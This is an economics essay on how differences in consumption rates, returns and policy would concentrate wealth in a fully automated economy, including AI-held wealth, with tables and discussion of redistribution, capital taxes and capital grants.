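Suppose the owners of 90% of human wealth consume 3% of their wealth a year, the owners of the other 10% consume 0.1% of theirs, and everyone earns the same return. After a century, the spenders have e^(−3), or 5%, of what they would have had without consuming anything. The savers have e^(−0.1), or 90%. Total human wealth is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 90%, or about 13.5%, of what it would have been with no consumption.

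| Years | Human wealth, relative to consuming nothing | Same, if everyone consumed 3% | Average consumption rate | Savers' share of human wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 10% |
| 50 | 30% | 22% | 2.1% | 32% |
| 100 | 13.5% | 5% | 1.1% | 67% |
| 200 | 8.4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 97% |

Nobody in this example becomes more frugal. The average falls only because the savers own more and more of the total.

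If people started with 90% of the world's wealth and patient AIs with 10%, people would hold more than half for about 123 years, compared with 73 years if everyone consumed 3%. After that, people's share depends almost entirely on how much the savers owned at the start. The savers start with 9% of the world's wealth, which is a tenth of all human wealth, while the AIs start with 10%. If the savers consumed nothing, the ratio of their wealth to the AIs' would never change, and people would keep at least 47% of the world's wealth forever. If the savers had started with 1% of human wealth instead, people's share would fall to about 8%.

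Today's billionaires probably couldn't offset much of everyone else's consumption. UBS's *Global Wealth Report 2026* (2026) covers 56 markets that hold over 92% of the world's wealth. Its figures add up to about $518 trillion at the end of 2025, which implies roughly $560 trillion worldwide. Billionaires own $19.7 trillion (UBS, 2026), or about 3.5% of the worldwide total. If they consumed 0.1% of their wealth a year and everyone else consumed 3%, human wealth after a century would be 8% of what it would have been with no consumption. If billionaires consumed 1.7%, the rough upper limit for the richest 400 American households, it would be 5.4%, barely more than if everyone consumed 3%.

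### Ramsey's conjecture and Becker's proof

Ramsey predicted that patient families would reach bliss while impatient ones fell to bare subsistence. He assumed that families live forever and that the return on capital falls as capital builds up. A family raises its spending over time when the return exceeds its discount rate and cuts it when the return is lower, so its spending can settle only at one of those two extremes. By the time spending settles, the impatient families have spent their capital and borrowed as much as anyone would lend.

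The claim that the most patient people end up with all the capital is known as Ramsey's conjecture. It depends on families lasting forever. In the same paper, Ramsey also considered people who care nothing for their heirs, start life with no capital and spend all their savings before they die. Patient people then still hold more capital than impatient ones, but they never end up with all of it because each generation starts from nothing.

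The economist Robert Becker proved a version of the conjecture in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980). His model has no bliss point. In the steady state, the households with the lowest discount rate own all the capital and everyone else lives on wages.

Suppose two households have discount rates of 2% and 4%, and capital earns 6% at first. Both save, which gradually lowers the return. Once the return falls below 4%, the household with the 4% discount rate starts spending its wealth, while the more patient household keeps saving until the return reaches 2%. At that return, the less patient household still prefers to consume more now, so it keeps spending its wealth until it has only its wages. The proof assumes that households live forever, face no risk and have constant discount rates, that the return falls as capital grows, and that nobody can borrow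 against future wages.

The result is weaker if new households keep arriving. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025) models an economy that newcomers enter with no wealth. The most patient households may still end up with all the capital, but in some cases less patient households keep part of it permanently. In a fully automated economy, though, newcomers would also have no wages to save from, so their arrival may not weaken the result much.

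### Who inherits an automated economy

If machines can replace workers completely, the return on capital need not fall as capital accumulates. According to the economist Takashi Hayashi, the standard model with a constant interest rate divides households into those whose wealth shrinks towards zero or a subsistence level and those whose wealth grows without limit. With a 30% return, anyone with a discount rate below 30% is in the second group. Almost everyone who owned something would therefore keep getting richer, though most would own an ever smaller share of the total.

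The people who end up richest also may not be those with the lowest discount rate. An owner's wealth grows at (r − ρ)/γ, so its growth depends on curvature (γ) as well as the discount rate (ρ). At a 30% return, wealth grows by 14.5% a year for someone with a discount rate of 1% and a curvature of 2, but by 27% for someone with a discount rate of 3% and a curvature of 1. If they start with equal wealth, the second person is about 500 times as rich after fifty years. Curvature makes no difference in Becker's steady state, because nobody's consumption is growing.

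Trammell and Patel expect the world to end up owned by people who start out richest, save the most, invest well and can commit themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. Investing well here means following something close to the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Suppose a gamble either doubles the money staked or loses 60% of it, with equal odds. Its average return is 20%, but someone who stakes everything each year will usually end up poor, because a win followed by a loss turns $100 into $80. Someone who stakes a third of their wealth each year can expect typical growth of about 3% a year, the highest rate any fixed fraction achieves.

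Committing to save matters because a family that wasted its fortune could never recover. In the past, the heirs could work and save to rebuild it, but people without wages or capital have no income to save. Trammell and Patel therefore expect more families to use trusts that limit how fast descendants can spend.

People fall behind if they earn lower returns, just as they do if they consume more. Small investors may well earn lower returns than large ones because they often can't buy shares in private companies, which have grown from 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 to 19%.

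The weights may also shift before anyone has had time to save. The wealthiest tenth of Americans own 93% of the public shares that households hold, and the bottom half own 1%. Real estate, usually their homes, makes up about half of the poorer group's wealth. If AI makes companies far more valuable and does little for ordinary houses, shareholders' habits will dominate the average almost at once.

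All this assumes that returns stay high however much capital there is. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts this. Land or energy may run short, and rapid progress makes older machines obsolete, so investors need a higher return to cover the loss. Capital's share of income might rise to 60% or 70% and stop there. That would help people without capital, who would keep their wages, but savers would still end up with the capital, as they do in Becker's model.

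### What a high living standard for everyone would cost

If a few savers came to own most of human wealth, everyone else might want a share of it, and redistributing it would give money to people who still need to buy things. The table shows the yearly cost of various living standards for 8.3 billion people, as a share of human wealth. The first row is roughly what the world's households consume today, about $65 trillion a year, much of which they pay for from wages.

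| Yearly consumption per person | Now | After tenfold growth in wealth | After thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | 12% | 1.2% | 0.01% |
| $40,000 | 59% | 5.9% | 0.06% |
| $100,000 | 148% | 15% | 0.15% |
| $1 million | 1,480% | 148% | 1.5% |

The guaranteed income of $40,000 that Bostrom and colleagues imagined is impossible today, but it would be expensive after tenfold growth and trivial after thousandfold growth. If wealth grew by 27% a year, tenfold growth would take just under ten years and thousandfold growth about 29. If people waited until wealth had grown tenfold and then consumed $40,000 each forever, the long-run loss would be 20% at a 30% return. If they waited for thousandfold growth, the loss would be 0.2%. Mowshowitz says in *Dos Capital* that a very small tax could support everybody in such a world, and these figures support that claim if the $40,000 standard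 stays fixed. If people's idea of a decent life rose in step with wealth, the cost would not shrink as a share of wealth.

These sums use today's prices. Cheaper machine-made goods would lower the cost, but a living standard that included a human nurse or a house near the sea could become much more expensive.

Waiting twenty extra years to save a fifth of humanity's wealth would be hard on people who are poor now. About two-fifths of adults in the markets UBS covers have less than $10,000, and together they own 0.6% of the wealth. A gift that doubled their wealth would reduce humanity's long-run share very little, even if they spent the whole gift at once.

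### A large total that few people own

In the example of the frugal tenth, suppose a government moves wealth from savers to spenders every year so that the spenders always own 90%. If nobody changes their habits, the average consumption rate stays at 2.7%. After a century, human wealth is 6.7% of what it would have been with no consumption, compared with 13.5% without the transfers. The spenders own 6 of those 6.7 percentage points, but would have owned only 4.5 of the 13.5.

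So the transfers make the majority a third richer but leave humanity as a whole half as rich. Which outcome is better depends on what the savers want and who decides how they use their wealth. The larger total is worth more to nearly everyone if the savers hold it for ends that most people share. But if they hold it to rule over other people, the majority may not care much whether it loses its influence to them or to AIs. Mowshowitz would be delighted to have a thousand times his current wealth while others own galaxies, but he accepts that great wealth soon brings power.

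The majority might do even better by letting the savers accumulate for a century and only then taking enough to own 90% of human wealth, which would give it 12.2 percentage points instead of 6. But the savers would see this coming and might consume their wealth first, or use it to stop anyone from taking it. Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because society will no longer need to reward hard work. It is much less clear that democracy would last a century if a small group owned most human wealth and had robots to defend it.

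### How policies change the consumption rate

**Spending rules** limit the rate directly. Trammell and Patel discuss a minimum, like the one American foundations face, to stop the thriftiest people's wealth from outgrowing everyone else's. They also mention a maximum, to stop people from using up wealth that they and their heirs will need. The table applies both rules to the frugal tenth and their neighbours.

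| Policy | Human wealth after 100 years, relative to consuming nothing | Spenders' share of it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 33% |
| Yearly transfers | 6.7% | 90% |
| Everyone consumes at least 3% | 5% | 90% |
| Nobody consumes more than 1% | 42% | 79% |

A minimum on spending makes ownership more equal by forcing savers to waste money. Mowshowitz expects it to cause enormous destruction, though owners might escape it by counting research that is really an investment as spending. A maximum does far more for the total and still leaves most wealth with the majority, but it would be cruel if governments imposed it early. If everyone owned an equal share of today's wealth, 1% of each share would be about $675 a year. After thousandfold growth, it would be $675,000 a year.

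The effect of **taxes on capital** depends on who receives the money. An owner with a curvature of 2 and a discount rate of 1% who earns a 10% return consumes 5.5% of their wealth each year. A 2% yearly wealth tax cuts their return to 8% and their consumption to 4.5%. Total consumption is then 6.5% of the owner's wealth if the recipients spend all the tax money, 4.5% if they invest it all, and 5.5%, the same as before the tax, if they spend half.

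While people still work, such taxes may not even help workers. Albrecht argues that the taxes reduce capital and therefore wages. Carroll and Young (2018) likewise find that redistribution through a capital income tax lowers both workers' and capitalists' incomes, and narrows inequality because capitalists' incomes fall more. Full automation would remove the harm to wages, but lower saving would then slow growth.

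A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared out equally, doesn't penalise saving, because it raises the price of consumption by the same proportion every year. Trammell and Patel point out that wealth would still eventually become completely concentrated.

Inheritance taxes probably discourage saving less than taxes people pay while alive, because about half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. But dividing one large estate among many less wealthy heirs, who tend to use up their inheritances within a decade, may raise consumption a lot.

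**Capital grants** avoid this problem if the recipients can't spend them straight away. Around 130 million babies are born each year, so giving each one $10,000 would cost about 0.2% of today's wealth annually. If the money stayed invested for twenty years, each child would have $67,000 at a 10% return or $1.9 million at 30%, and could then choose whether to spend it or keep it invested.

Redistribution would also change which families gain influence. Trammell and Patel say that if governments capped inequality, the families with the most children might come to dominate. Stefanski and Trew (2019) argue that patient people tend to have more children and pass on their patience, so average patience could keep rising. But they use this to explain a fall in interest rates over millennia, and a process that slow would not matter in a contest that people could lose within a century.

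**Taxing AI owners** would do more for people's share than any of these. Suppose a government taxes all wealth at the same rate, including wealth that patient AIs control, and pays the proceeds to people. If the AIs reinvest whatever they have left and the tax rate is below people's consumption rate, then

**people's long-run share = tax rate ÷ people's consumption rate.**

With a 1% tax and a 3% consumption rate, people would keep a third of the world's wealth permanently, no matter how little they saved. A 3% tax would stop their share from falling at all.

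The analysis so far assumes that nobody taxes away anyone's property. If governments did try to tax it, they might find the tax very hard to enforce, because owners who dislike it can put their new investment elsewhere. Trammell and Patel calculate that at a 5% return, a lower-tax country takes about a decade to hold twice as much of an investor's capital as a higher-tax one, but at a 100% return only a year. AI owners who didn't need to live near their machines could also build in international waters or in space, where no government could easily collect taxes.
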